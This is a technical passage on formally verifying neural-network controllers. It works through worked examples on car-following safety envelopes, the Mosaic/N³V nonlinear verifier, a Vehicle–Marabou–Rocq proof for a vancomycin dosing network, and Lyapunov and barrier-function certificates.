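Sometimes the violation leads directly to a crash, as when the two-neuron network coasts at 45 metres while closing at 20 m/s. Teuber and colleagues found a similar case in a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 neurons. They sampled starting states from the violating regions and obtained a trajectory that ends in a collision after a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 metres and a closing speed of about 25 m/s. With their maximum braking of 100 m/s², a gap of a little over 3 metres would have been enough to avoid the collision.

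In other cases the action is harmless because the envelope accounts for a situation that does not occur. The network v⁺ = −3·ReLU(p) fails the check for T = 0.5. But if the controller runs every 0.1 seconds, the car covers at most 30 per cent of the remaining distance before the next decision and never reaches 0. The network passes when the check is repeated with T = 0.1 in the formula. A harmless action may also fail the check because the envelope is too narrow.

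The state may also never occur, because the check covers the whole invariant, including states that this network never reaches. The two-neuron network never speeds up, so if a trip starts with a closing speed of 17 m/s or less, the car never closes at 20 m/s and the violation at 45 metres has no effect.

Simulating the system from a violating state can reveal a crash, but it cannot show that the violation is harmless. In the highway study, the verifier returned 14,917 regions with violations. Prebet and colleagues ran simulations from one representative input in each region and found 538 crashes when the car in front followed the simulator's usual driving model, and 3,593 when it made an emergency stop. Many violations that looked harmless in ordinary traffic were therefore dangerous, and the proof has to cover emergency stops too.

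### Restricting the check to a range of values

Designers train a network on a limited range of inputs, and it can behave arbitrarily outside that range. The following car's invariant has no such limits and includes gaps of many kilometres. A check over the whole invariant could therefore fail because of states that don't matter in practice.

VerSAILLE lets the user state a range R for each variable. In their cruise-control query, Teuber and colleagues limited the gap to between 0 and 100 metres and the relative speed to at most 200 m/s in either direction. Formally, they add a test after the plant:

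init and R → [(ctrl ; plant ; ?R)∗] safe

The envelope needs no new proof, because a test can only remove runs, and any property that holds after every run still holds after those that remain. The verifier then only has to examine states in both the invariant and the range.

However, the guarantee no longer covers runs that leave the range, because the failed test discards them. Suppose the car in front pulls away until the gap exceeds 100 metres. That round is still safe, because the network chose its last action inside the range and that action passed the check, but the next decision is unchecked. If the network then accelerates hard and its car returns to the 100-metre mark closing at 35 m/s, it needs 122.5 metres to stop closing. The car is back inside the range but outside the invariant, and it will crash.

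This gap in the guarantee disappears if the system cannot leave the range. The two-neuron network is an example. Let R be the condition v ≥ −17, with no limit on the gap. While the gap is closing, the network coasts only if p is at least 5 − 2v. At the smallest such gap, the monitor's condition for coasting becomes

10(5 − 1.5v) > v²

which is true for all closing speeds up to about 17.8 m/s. The states in which the network brakes partially give no tighter limit, full braking is always allowed, and an opening gap causes no difficulty because the network never speeds up. The network therefore passes the check for every state of the invariant with v ≥ −17.

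The network never returns a negative a, so v never falls, and a run that starts in this range stays in it. So although the network crashes at 20 m/s, it is safe for a trip of any length if the trip starts inside the invariant with a closing speed of at most 17 m/s and the car in front keeps a constant speed.

### After retraining

After retraining, only the network query has to be repeated, because the envelope, the invariant and the monitor don't depend on the network's weights. Teuber and colleagues analysed the cruise-control system once and used the resulting formulas for a small network, a large one and a retrained version of the large one.

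Other changes require more or less work depending on which part of the argument they affect:

| Change | What has to be done again |
|---|---|
| New weights or another number of neurons | The network query |
| New value of T, A or B | The network query, with the new number inserted |
| Scores for fixed commands instead of an acceleration | The refinement proof, the monitor and the query |
| New equations of motion | The envelope's proof and everything after it |

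Reusing a proof saves more human work than computing time. For the highway study, KeYmaera X needed about three minutes to check all eight proofs, including those for the refinement and the simplified monitor. The query for the first network took 3.6 hours, including the time to list every region with violations, and the query for a smaller, retrained network took 1.9 hours.

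## Checking nonlinear safety conditions on a network

VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, turns the safety of a closed loop into a query about the network alone, but most network verifiers cannot read that query. For the following car with B = 5 and T = 0.5, it asks for a gap p and a rate of change v with

p > 0 and 10p > v² and an action a that fails the monitor

An action violates the monitor only if it fails all three cases, and the case that permits a range of actions can fail in several ways. The query therefore contains squares such as v² and (v + 0.5a)² inside many layers of "and" and "or".

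Linear verifiers such as nnenum and Marabou require linear inequalities in a fixed arrangement. The input conditions come first and must all hold. They are followed by a list of alternatives for the outputs, each a set of conditions that must all hold. The aircraft queries from Teuber's team contain up to 112 different inequalities, nested up to nine levels deep.

Researchers have found two ways around this obstacle. The Mosaic algorithm breaks the nonlinear query into pieces that a linear verifier can handle, then checks the results exactly. The other approach is to look for a safety argument that needs only a linear condition on the network, and to prove everything nonlinear in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a human-written proof.

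### Enclosing a square between two lines

Mosaic surrounds each nonlinear inequality with linear ones. Take v² for v between −20 and 0. The straight line through the two ends of the curve (the chord) lies above it, and the tangent at v = −10 lies below it:

−20v − 100 ≤ v² ≤ −20v

The car's condition 10p > v² therefore lies between two linear conditions. It implies the weaker one, p > −2v − 10, and follows from the stronger one, p > −2v.

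| v (m/s) | Gap required by p > −2v − 10 (m) | Gap required by 10p > v² (m) | Gap required by p > −2v (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| −10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The band between the two lines is 10 metres wide, and within it the linear conditions do not determine whether a state is inside the invariant. If the program halves the range of v and draws a chord and a tangent on each half, the band shrinks to 2.5 metres. The same lines work for (v + 0.5a)², because the linear expression v + 0.5a can replace v.

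N³V, the tool that implements Mosaic for ReLU networks, gets its bounds from the existing algorithm OVERT. These bounds are piecewise linear, so they can contain the larger or smaller of several linear functions. If the pieces depend on one variable, N³V splits the range of that variable. If they depend on several, it replaces the larger of two linear functions with a single linear upper bound, for which Teuber and colleagues derived a formula. For max(0, z), this formula gives the same upper line that verifiers use for a ReLU neuron.

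The linear inequalities are additions to the query and do not replace the nonlinear ones. For the car, Mosaic adds two statements:

- if 10p > v², then p > −2v − 10
- if p > −2v, then 10p > v²

Both are true for every v in the range, so the query keeps its meaning. Mosaic also uses one enclosure for the whole query. If one part of the query requires 10p > v² and another requires the opposite, separate enclosures would make the verifier search the band between the lines twice.

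### Dividing the inputs into tiles

The nested "and" and "or" need a different treatment. Expanding the query into a long list of alternatives and calling the verifier once for each wastes work, because many alternatives concern the same inputs. For example, the car may brake too weakly or exceed its acceleration limit over the same set of gaps and speeds. Checking these alternatives in two separate calls would compute the network's outputs for those inputs twice.

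Mosaic groups the alternatives by their inputs. It replaces each inequality by a variable that is true or false, and uses a SAT solver, a program for propositional logic, as follows:

1. Find an assignment of true and false that makes the whole query true.
2. Keep the values of the linear inequalities that involve only the network's inputs. Together they cut out a convex piece of the input space, which the developers call an azulejo, after the Portuguese tiles.
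3. Find every combination of the other linear inequalities that makes the query true on this tile, and join these combinations with "or". This gives one query in the form a linear verifier accepts.
4. Record the nonlinear inequalities that belong to the tile, for a later check.
5. Exclude the tile and start again, until no assignment remains.

Two tiles never overlap, because at least one inequality is true on one and false on the other. The verifier therefore never analyses the same input twice. A solver for real arithmetic discards combinations of inequalities that propositional logic allows but no real numbers satisfy, such as v > 0 together with v < −5.

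The table shows the effect on three queries. The aircraft queries differ in the advice that the system gave previously.

| Query | Combinations allowed by the logic alone | Left after the arithmetic check | Calls to the linear verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2,400 | 86 | 20 |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 |
| Aircraft, "strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min" | 39 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 |

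The drop from 39 trillion to 19,000 overstates the benefit of the tiles. Most of the drop comes from discarding contradictory combinations early, and grouping by inputs accounts for the last factor of about 3.5. The 39 trillion is also a calculated upper limit, and DNNV, an existing tool that expands queries, might generate fewer combinations. A direct comparison was impossible because DNNV does not accept nonlinear conditions.

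Networks that choose among fixed commands need an extra step. The aircraft networks return nine scores, which can be ordered in 362,880 ways. Only which score is best matters, so N³V uses a single true-or-false variable for "this score is the best" instead of enumerating the orders.

### Testing candidates exactly

The linear verifier ignores the nonlinear inequalities, so some of the violations it finds are false alarms. For example, the two-neuron cruise controller from the earlier sections coasts whenever p + 2v is at least 5. For a closing car, coasting fails the monitor if 10p + 5v ≤ v². The linear verifier uses only the bound v² ≤ −20v, so it searches for states with 10p + 5v ≤ −20v, or p ≤ −2.5v.

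One such state is p = 29.5 and v = −12. Here 10p + 5v is 235 and v² is 144, so coasting is safe and the alarm is false. However, the network is not safe everywhere it coasts. At p = 45 and v = −20, 10p + 5v is 350 and v² is 400, so coasting leads to a crash.

Mosaic avoids this mistake by checking a whole region at once. From the candidate state it works out the largest region on which the network computes the same affine function, which in this case is the region where a = 0. It then asks Z3, a general solver for arithmetic, whether any state in this region violates the original condition:

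p + 2v ≥ 5 and 10p > v² and 10p + 5v ≤ v²

Z3 can decide this exactly, and the answer is yes for closing speeds above about 17.8 m/s. If the region had ended at 17 m/s, the answer would have been no, and N³V would have discarded the region and all its candidates.

A formula in p and v replaces the network's output, so the Z3 query would have only those two variables even if the network had thousands of neurons.

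N³V finds all regions with candidates using nnenum, which follows sets of inputs through the network and splits them where a neuron changes sign. Another complete verifier could also find these regions by returning one counterexample at a time. After each one, the program would compute the region containing it, exclude that region and run the verifier again.

Both the enclosure and the exact check are useful in practice. On a cruise-control network with 256 neurons, N³V had to discard 5,658 false regions without the linear enclosure and 1,889 with a coarse one. Finer enclosures did not always help, since the next finer setting left 5,604 false regions. For one of the aircraft networks, the enclosure alone produced false alarms, so the safety proof needed the exact check.

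### Why the answer is sound and complete

N³V reports "safe" only if no violation exists within the range of values the user has set. The added inequalities do not change the query, and the tiles together cover every state that could violate it. Ignoring the nonlinear inequalities only enlarges the set that the linear verifier searches. Every real violation therefore lies in a region that nnenum lists. N³V discards a region only after Z3 has shown that it contains no violation.

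The procedure reports "unsafe" only if Z3 has found a state that satisfies both the original nonlinear query and the network's exact formula. It always ends, because there are finitely many tiles and regions, and an algorithm can decide any statement about polynomials over the real numbers.

This argument requires a piecewise linear network. The output of a network with sigmoid neurons is curved, so in general an affine function can't replace the network on any region. A time limit for Z3 also makes the verifier incomplete, though still sound, because a region on which time runs out counts as a possible violation. Teuber and colleagues set a limit of 4 seconds in one of their studies.

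### The worst case and the comparison with general solvers

For a query with M inequalities about a network with N neurons and I inputs, the worst-case running time of N³V grows like

2^(M + N + 2^I)

Applying an exact algorithm for polynomials to the whole network would give a running time of 2^(M + 2^(N + I)). The tool's running time is doubly exponential only in the number of inputs. For two inputs and 256 neurons, N + 2^I is 260, whereas 2^(N + I) has 78 digits. A running time of 2^260 would still be impractical, so the tool relies on most neurons keeping the same sign within a tile.

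Teuber's team also gave two of the cruise-control queries to general solvers, with the network written out as a formula. The first network has violations, and the second is a retrained version without violations in the range checked.

| Program | Network with violations | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| N³V | 87 s | 124 s |
| Z3 | "unknown" after 510 s | "unknown" after 1,793 s |
| Z3++ | "unknown" after 2,550 s | "unknown" after 2,269 s |
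| cvc5, dReal, MathSAT | no answer within 12 hours | no answer within 12 hours |
| Mathematica | out of memory | out of memory |

Z3 fails when given the whole problem, but N³V uses it successfully for the small exact checks, so the gain comes from how Mosaic divides the problem. An older technique for aircraft networks, which approximates the safe region with boxes, had not finished after 50 hours on the first network.

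The comparison is from 2024 and covers only two closely related networks. Dedicated network verifiers have since begun to accept nonlinear conditions, as the 2026 competition showed.

### A safety argument with a linear condition

Vancomycert, a dosing controller by Sirman and colleagues, avoids nonlinear queries. Its network takes as input the concentration of the antibiotic vancomycin in the patient's blood, along with the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs the next dose. The controller is safe if the concentration never exceeds a limit C_safe.

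The model treats the body as a single volume of fluid. A dose D that the patient swallows at time 0 contributes the concentration

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ the rate at which it eliminates it, and V the volume. The concentration rises while absorption dominates, peaks at the time t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), and then falls.

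The formula looks difficult for a linear verifier, but its exponentials involve only time and the patient's constants. The dose appears just once, as a factor. The peak is therefore K·D, where K is a fixed number for a given patient. If c is the concentration when the network chooses a dose, the dose is safe if

c + K·D ≤ C_safe

This is linear in the network's input c and its output D.

### Computing one dose limit

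Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give a set of constants that serves for an illustration: kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and C_safe = 30. The peak comes at t* = ln(4.5/3.5) ≈ 0.2513. The two exponentials are then about 0.41495 and 0.32274, so

K = 0.45 × (0.41495 − 0.32274) ≈ 0.0415

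If the blood already contains a concentration of 10, the dose may add at most 20, which allows a dose of about 482.0.

A verifier cannot use the exponentials directly because they may be irrational, so the user supplies rational bounds, here 0.4149 to 0.4150 for the first and 0.3227 to 0.3228 for the second. To be safe, the calculation must overestimate K. Because kₐ is greater than kₑ, it uses the upper bound of the first exponential and the lower bound of the second. This gives K = 0.041535 and a limit of 481.5, so rounding lowers the dose limit by about a thousandth.

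If kₐ is smaller than kₑ, both kₐ − kₑ and the difference of the exponentials are negative. Their quotient is still positive, but the bounds have to be swapped. The explanation in Sirman and colleagues reverses the two cases, though the code they used for the verification is correct. Anyone who followed the explanation with the constants above would get a limit of about 482.6, which is slightly more than the model allows, so the resulting proof would be unsound.

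### From one dose to a whole treatment

The total concentration is the sum of the contributions of all doses, and the safety proof is the induction over doses outlined earlier. Doses are at least t* apart, so every earlier dose has peaked by the next decision, and their combined contribution can only fall from its value at that time, c. The new dose adds at most K·D, so the condition keeps the total within the limit.

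Sirman and colleagues describe the sum of the doses' contributions as an overestimate of the true concentration. In their model the sum is exact, because elimination is proportional to concentration, so calculating elimination separately for each dose gives the same total as calculating it for all doses together. The sum therefore adds no hidden safety margin to the proof.

The theorem's total also counts only the doses the controller gives, not any drug already in the blood at the start. The same induction would cover this drug if its concentration only falls, since the condition on the first dose already includes it. The induction would not cover a patient who swallowed another dose just before treatment began and is still absorbing it.

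### Vehicle, Marabou and Rocq

A language called Vehicle connects the two parts of the proof. The user writes the condition on the network once, and Vehicle translates it into a training objective, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a file for a proof assistant. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Vehicle's type checker can catch mismatched vector sizes before verification starts. They also note that Vehicle works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR, a similar language. However, CAISAR has no connection to proof assistants.

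For the dosing network, the query covers every concentration from 0 to C_safe, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. The network takes scaled inputs, but Vehicle includes the scaling in the query, so the user can state the condition in clinical units. Marabou confirmed the condition for a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons.

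To verify that c + K·D ≤ C_safe, a verifier has to search for a counterexample where c + K·D > C_safe, but Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities. The team therefore verified the stricter condition c + K·D < C_safe. This would require a negative dose when c equals C_safe, so they used two separate conditions. When c is up to 99 per cent of C_safe, the strict condition applies. Above that, the network must return a dose below a tiny threshold, which counts as zero. The pump's software must then treat such a dose as zero as well.

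Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, checks the rest. The theorem is that the total concentration always stays between 0 and C_safe, for any number of doses. The proof, about 1,200 lines long, shows that the peak is where the derivative is zero, that contributions from earlier doses only fall, and that the rational bounds enclose the exponentials. It treats kₐ, kₑ and V as symbols, so it covers all positive values with kₐ ≠ kₑ.

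The Marabou query, by contrast, contains these constants as numbers, so different constants need a new query. A hospital could run fewer queries by using the largest K in a group of patients, because a dose that satisfies the condition for the largest K also satisfies it for every smaller one.

The theorem rules out only overdoses. It would also hold for a network that never gives a meaningful dose, although untreated infections are dangerous too. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because they trained it only to demonstrate the method.

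### Swallowed or injected

The model assumes that patients swallow the drug. For severe infections in the blood or organs, doctors infuse vancomycin slowly into a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it. Patients swallow it mainly to treat infections of the gut itself. The model therefore doesn't match the treatment that motivates the study.

If the whole dose enters the blood at once, the peak is D/V. With V = 10, K rises from 0.0415 to 0.1, and the dose limit at a concentration of 10 falls from 482 to 200. A dose of 481 would then raise the concentration to about 58, almost twice the permitted maximum. A slow infusion has a lower peak, reached at the end of the infusion.

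The peak after an infusion of fixed length is still proportional to the dose, so the condition stays linear and the induction works as before, provided that each infusion ends before the next decision. However, the part of the Rocq proof that computes the peak would have to be rewritten. For drugs that patients swallow, Sirman's team expects the existing proof to apply with new constants.

### One specification for four proof assistants

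Vehicle could originally export conditions only to Agda, a proof assistant with little support for continuous mathematics. Daggitt and colleagues added exports to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, an industrial system. Each system represents the network as an unknown function assumed to satisfy the verified condition. The network's weights are not loaded, because earlier attempts to load trained networks into proof assistants supported only three kinds of operation and became too slow as the networks grew.

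They tested all four systems on a car that drives along a straight road in a crosswind, a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore had solved in 1990 for a handwritten controller. In each time step the wind changes by at most 1, and the car measures its distance from the middle of the road with an error of at most 0.25. The network reads the latest measurement x₀ and the previous one x₁, and returns a change a in the sideways velocity. Its condition is

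if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, then |a + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

These numbers come from substituting a into the equations of motion, which cancels the old position and velocity. The next position is then the change in the wind, minus twice the latest measurement error, plus the previous error, plus the amount by which a differs from x₁ − 2x₀. In absolute value, the first three terms are at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the last is below 1.25, so the car stays less than 3 units from the middle. Its next measurement is therefore below 3.25, so the condition applies again in the next step. By induction, the guarantee holds for a journey of any length.

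Each new connection took little code compared with the roughly 60,000 lines of Vehicle that handle training and verification:

| Proof assistant | New code in the proof assistant (lines) | New code in Vehicle (lines) | Mathematics available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | 396 | 772 | Rational numbers, no differential equations |
| Rocq | 1,158 | 720 | Derivatives, exponentials, proved numerical bounds |
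| Isabelle/HOL | 178 | 981 | Most of what the dosing proof needs |
| Imandra | 1,739 | 862 | Real numbers, but no exponentials or derivatives |

The last column shows why the team proved the crosswind example in all four systems but the dosing example only in Rocq. The crosswind model moves in discrete steps and needs only addition and multiplication, whereas the dosing model is continuous.

### Which approach fits which system

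Vancomycert works because a linear condition happens to imply safety. In the car-following example, where the physics is nonlinear, the linear chord condition p > −2v is stricter than 10p > v², but it is not an invariant. From 40 metres at a closing speed of 20 m/s, one second of full braking leaves a gap of 22.5 metres at 15 m/s, but the chord condition requires more than 30 metres at that speed.

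The condition p > −4v works for closing speeds up to 20 m/s, because p + 4v never decreases under full braking. However, it requires 80 metres at 20 m/s, twice the true stopping distance. Combining two linear conditions reduces this to 60 metres, and combining four reduces it to 50, so the designer can accept a more complex condition in return for a shorter required distance. Mosaic can use the exact condition, which avoids this trade-off.

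| | Mosaic and N³V | Vehicle with a proof assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | An envelope with a safety proof, which may already exist | An invariant with a linear condition, and a proof (about 1,200 lines for the dosing model) |
| Condition on the network | Polynomial, with any arrangement of "and" and "or" | Linear, with the present verifiers |
| Largest network checked | 270 neurons | 192 hidden neurons |
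| Link between the two proofs | A theorem on paper, applied by hand | Generated from one specification |

The network sizes are weak evidence of the limits of either approach. Teuber and colleagues consider 270 neurons to be at the frontier for properties that cover the whole input space. The dosing network was small by choice. Sirman and colleagues cite a figure of 68 million nodes for Marabou, but that figure may not hold for queries that cover every patient.

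Both approaches rely on programs that have not been proved correct. A "safe" answer from N³V depends on N³V itself, the SAT solver, nnenum and Z3. The Vehicle approach depends on the Vehicle compiler and Marabou, because Rocq accepts the verified condition as an axiom without checking it. A bug in Marabou could therefore make the theorem about the patient false, even though Rocq checked every other step.

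The two approaches differ more in how they connect the network query to the proof. Daggitt and colleagues, who include Teuber, criticise the earlier work because a person has to make sure the query matches the proof in KeYmaera X. Vehicle generates both sides from the same text. For Agda and Rocq, it can also store a fingerprint of the verified network file, which shows whether someone has replaced the network since.

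A mismatch between constants in the dosing example shows why such a link is useful. The printed verifier command sets kₐ to 3.5 and kₑ to 4.5, while the printed Rocq file swaps them, probably because the command and the file come from different runs. With the command's values, the dose limit at a concentration of 10 would be about 620. In a patient with the Rocq file's constants, this dose would raise the concentration to almost 36, above the limit of 30. Vehicle guards against such mismatches by saving the constants during verification and using the saved values for the export.

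Connecting the tools more closely may reduce the need to trust the verifier. Imandra already contains a checker for Marabou's proofs that has itself been proved correct, and Daggitt's team plans to connect it so that the proof assistant could also check the verifier's result. Vehicle can already express nonlinear conditions, but it cannot yet pass them to a tool like N³V because the existing nonlinear verifiers do not support version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB query format.

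## Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and robust-control conditions

An envelope exists only where someone has already worked out which actions are safe, and nobody has written the counterpart of 2Bp > v² for most drones or robot arms. Control theory also offers theorems that hold for any plant and any controller, provided that the user supplies a function of the state with certain properties. The user can reuse these theorems without proving them again, but has to check their conditions for each new pair of network and plant, because the conditions involve both together.

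### Lyapunov functions

The oldest of these theorems goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's work of 1892 and concerns convergence to a target state x*. Write x⁺ = g(x) for one round of the closed loop. In the version that Li and colleagues give for discrete time, S is an invariant set that contains x*, and V is a function with three properties:

- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in S
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, with a fixed κ between 0 and 1

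Every trajectory that starts in S then converges to x*, because after t rounds V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the loop converges to x*, and S is a proven part of it.

For example, take the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, which drifts away from 0 by 20 per cent per round if the controller does nothing. The controller is a network with a single neuron, u = −tanh(x), whose output always lies between −1 and 1. The closed loop is

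x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(x)

and the candidate is V = x². V falls whenever x⁺ is closer to 0 than x is. For positive x this means 0.2x < tanh(x), which is true up to x ≈ 4.9995, and negative x behaves symmetrically.

| x | x⁺ | V(x) | V(x⁺) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.438 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 3.801 | 16 | 14.45 |
| 5.5 | 5.600 | 30.25 | 31.36 |

Beyond 5 the drift exceeds 1 per round, which is more than the controller can remove, and the state grows without limit. The guarantee is therefore local, covering only starting states between about −5 and 5, though it has no time limit. Guaranteeing a faster decrease in V narrows this range. With κ = 0.1, V falls by at least 10 per cent per round, but only for x between about −3.98 and 3.98.

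### Why trajectories must stay where V decreases

With one state variable and V = x², a falling V keeps the state inside the interval. With two variables, a trajectory can leave the region that a program has checked even while V is falling. Suppose that a program has checked the square in which x and y both lie between −1 and 1, that the loop there is

x⁺ = 0.5x + 2y and y⁺ = 0

and that V = x² + 9y². V falls at every point of the square except the origin. From the corner (1, 1), the next state is (2.5, 0). V has dropped from 10 to 6.25, but the state is now outside the square, where the loop may behave differently and V may rise.

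The usual remedy is to find the lowest value of V on the edge of the square, here 1 at the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and to claim only the states with V < 1. These states form an ellipse that covers 26 per cent of the square. A learned V needs more care because, in discrete time, a state can jump over the edge and land where V is low again. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) therefore take the minimum over a band around the checked region that is wide enough to contain every possible next state.

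Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, found a less wasteful condition. They choose a level ρ and require that every state x in the box satisfy at least one of the following:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x⁺ lies in the box

The states in the box with V < ρ then form an invariant set, which may touch the edge of the box. In the example, ρ can be almost 1.44 if κ is small, and the guaranteed region grows to about 35 per cent of the square.

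The condition does not constrain states with V ≥ ρ. This mattered when Yang and colleagues trained a controller for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. When they required V to fall throughout the box, a quick search kept finding violations during training, so they had no controller ready to verify. With the new condition, they obtained a proof.

### Barrier functions

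Many machines have to avoid danger without converging to anything. For these, control theorists use a barrier function h, which Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, define by three conditions. It is at least 0 in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and wherever h ≥ 0, its rate of change satisfies

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x)

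for a positive constant α. (They also allow some other functions of h on the right.) The left side multiplies each partial derivative of h by the rate at which that variable changes. The inequality lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches 0, so h is at least h(0)e^(−αt) at time t and never becomes negative.

The following car from the earlier sections has an obvious candidate, h = 10p − v², whose rate of change is 2v(5 − a). Take the two-neuron network, write w = −v for the closing speed, and let s = p + 2v. While the gap closes at no more than 20 m/s, there are three cases:

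- If s ≤ 0, the network brakes fully and h stays constant.
- If s lies between 0 and 5, then a = 5 − s, and h falls at the rate 2ws, which is at most 40s. Since h = 10s + w(20 − w), h is at least 10s, so it falls at a rate of at most 4h.
- If s ≥ 5, the car coasts and h falls at the rate 10w, which is at most 200. Here h is at least 50, so the rate is again at most 4h.

While the gap is widening, h does not fall, and the closing speed never rises because the network never accelerates the car. The condition therefore holds with α = 4, so by the theorem the car never crashes if it starts with h > 0 and a closing speed of at most 20 m/s.

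Yet the same network crashed from 45 metres at this speed when it updated its action every half second. The crash doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes continuous updates. With continuous updates, the gap never drops below 1.9 metres from the same start. The envelope for this car includes the reaction time T, so its proof covers the delay. A continuous-time barrier proof covers a digital controller only with an added argument about the motion between decisions.

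### Training a controller together with its certificate

A suitable V or h is rarely as easy to guess as in these examples, so researchers often train it as a second network, called a neural certificate. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Train the controller and the certificate on sampled states, with a penalty for every violated condition.
2. Search for states that still violate a condition.
3. Add these states to the training data and train again.
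4. When the search finds nothing more, run a sound verifier over the whole region. If it finds a violation, return to step 3.

Suppose the tanh controller has to work for x between −6 and 6. The search finds a violation at 5.5, and training might then change the controller to u = −1.3 tanh(x), for which V = x² falls for |x| up to 6.5. But if the motor cannot deliver more than 1, no training will help, because the state grows whenever |x| exceeds 5, whatever the controller does, and the designer has to accept a smaller region.

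Training both networks from random weights often fails. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the controller to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller computed from a linear approximation of the plant. They then train V for this controller, and finally train both together.

They also choose forms of V that are positive by construction. One is

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²

where G is a network built so that it stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν, with μ > 0. Whatever its weights, V is 0 at the origin and lies between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2 everywhere. This leaves only the decrease for the verifier to prove.

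The search in step 2 can take little compute. Earlier methods called a slow exact solver in every round, whereas Yang and colleagues follow gradients towards larger violations and run the verifier only after training. Controllers can also be trained on the verifier's own bounds, because α,β-CROWN can differentiate them with respect to the network's weights. Li and colleagues report that a quadrotor controller trained this way took a fifth of the time to verify. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) also uses such bounds in training, but its certificate is instead a way of measuring distance in which any two trajectories approach each other. This suits controllers that have to follow a moving target.

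### Checking the condition as one computation graph

To check a Lyapunov condition, α,β-CROWN receives a single function that contains everything:

F(x) = (1 − κ)V(x) − V(f(x, π(x)))

The program represents F as a computation graph, whose nodes are basic operations such as a sum, a product or one layer of neurons. The graph includes the controller π, the plant f and two copies of V, one for the current state and one for the next. The program then applies bound propagation and branch and bound to the whole graph until it has proved that F ≥ 0 on every piece.

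The tanh example with κ = 0 and x between 2 and 3 shows the advantage of a single graph. If a program bounds the two values of V separately, V(x) lies between 4 and 9 and V(x⁺) between 2.06 and 6.79. The difference V(x) − V(x⁺) could then be as low as −2.79, so these bounds do not prove that V decreases. Linear bounds keep the connection with x. The tangent to x² at 2.5 gives x² ≥ 5x − 6.25, and a chord for the square and another for tanh give (x⁺)² ≤ 4.724x − 7.385. The difference is therefore at least 0.276x + 1.135. On this interval that is at least 1.68, close to the true minimum of 1.94, which proves the decrease without splitting the interval.

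The program handles the "or" in Yang and colleagues' condition piece by piece. If the bounds show V ≥ ρ on a piece, the program does not need to check the decrease there. In continuous time, the condition contains the gradient of V, so the program first extends the graph with nodes that compute this gradient by the chain rule.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli use α,β-CROWN only to enclose the plant between affine functions on each cell of a grid. A mixed-integer solver, which handles linear or quadratic problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, then maximises V(x⁺) − V(x) over the cell. They encode the networks exactly, using a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU neuron whose input can change sign, so only the plant is approximated. A negative maximum proves that V decreases from every state in the cell.

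### The neighbourhood of the equilibrium

V does not strictly decrease at x*, where it is 0 before and after the round, and close to x* it decreases very little. In the tanh example, the decrease at x = 0.001 is less than a millionth. A program that tries to prove strict decrease on a box around x* can keep splitting the box forever, because one piece always contains x*.

One way out is a tolerance. In an example by Li and colleagues, κ is 0.1 and the program has to prove only that

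V(x⁺) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶

As long as the state stays in the checked region, V then settles at or below 10⁻⁵, because 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁵. With V = x², the state ends up within about 0.003 of the target, but the check does not prove that it gets any closer.

For continuous time, Li and colleagues use two levels of V, c₁ < c₂. The program checks the decrease only where V lies between them, and also checks that the motion never points out of the box at its edge. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ then reaches V ≤ c₁ within time ln(c₂/c₁)/κ and stays there. With c₂ = 1, c₁ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.1 per second, this takes at most about 92 seconds.

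Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that a result with such exclusions can establish practical stability, meaning that the state ends up near the target, but does not prove convergence. For a hovering drone the difference hardly matters if the excluded region is a millimetre wide. Sometimes convergence can be proved by hand. For x between 0 and 1, tanh(x) is at least 0.76x, so x⁺ is at most 0.44x and the tanh loop converges to 0.

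### What programs have certified

*Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a 2023 survey by Dawson, Gao and Fan, still listed scalable verification as an open problem. According to Yang and colleagues, methods based on general solvers had handled systems with two to four state variables. Their 2024 proofs took 33 seconds for a pendulum with two state variables and 1.1 hours for a quadrotor with six. The proof took 8.9 hours for a version in which the quadrotor detects the ground only through a distance sensor and a second network estimates the state. That system has eight variables, including the estimation errors.

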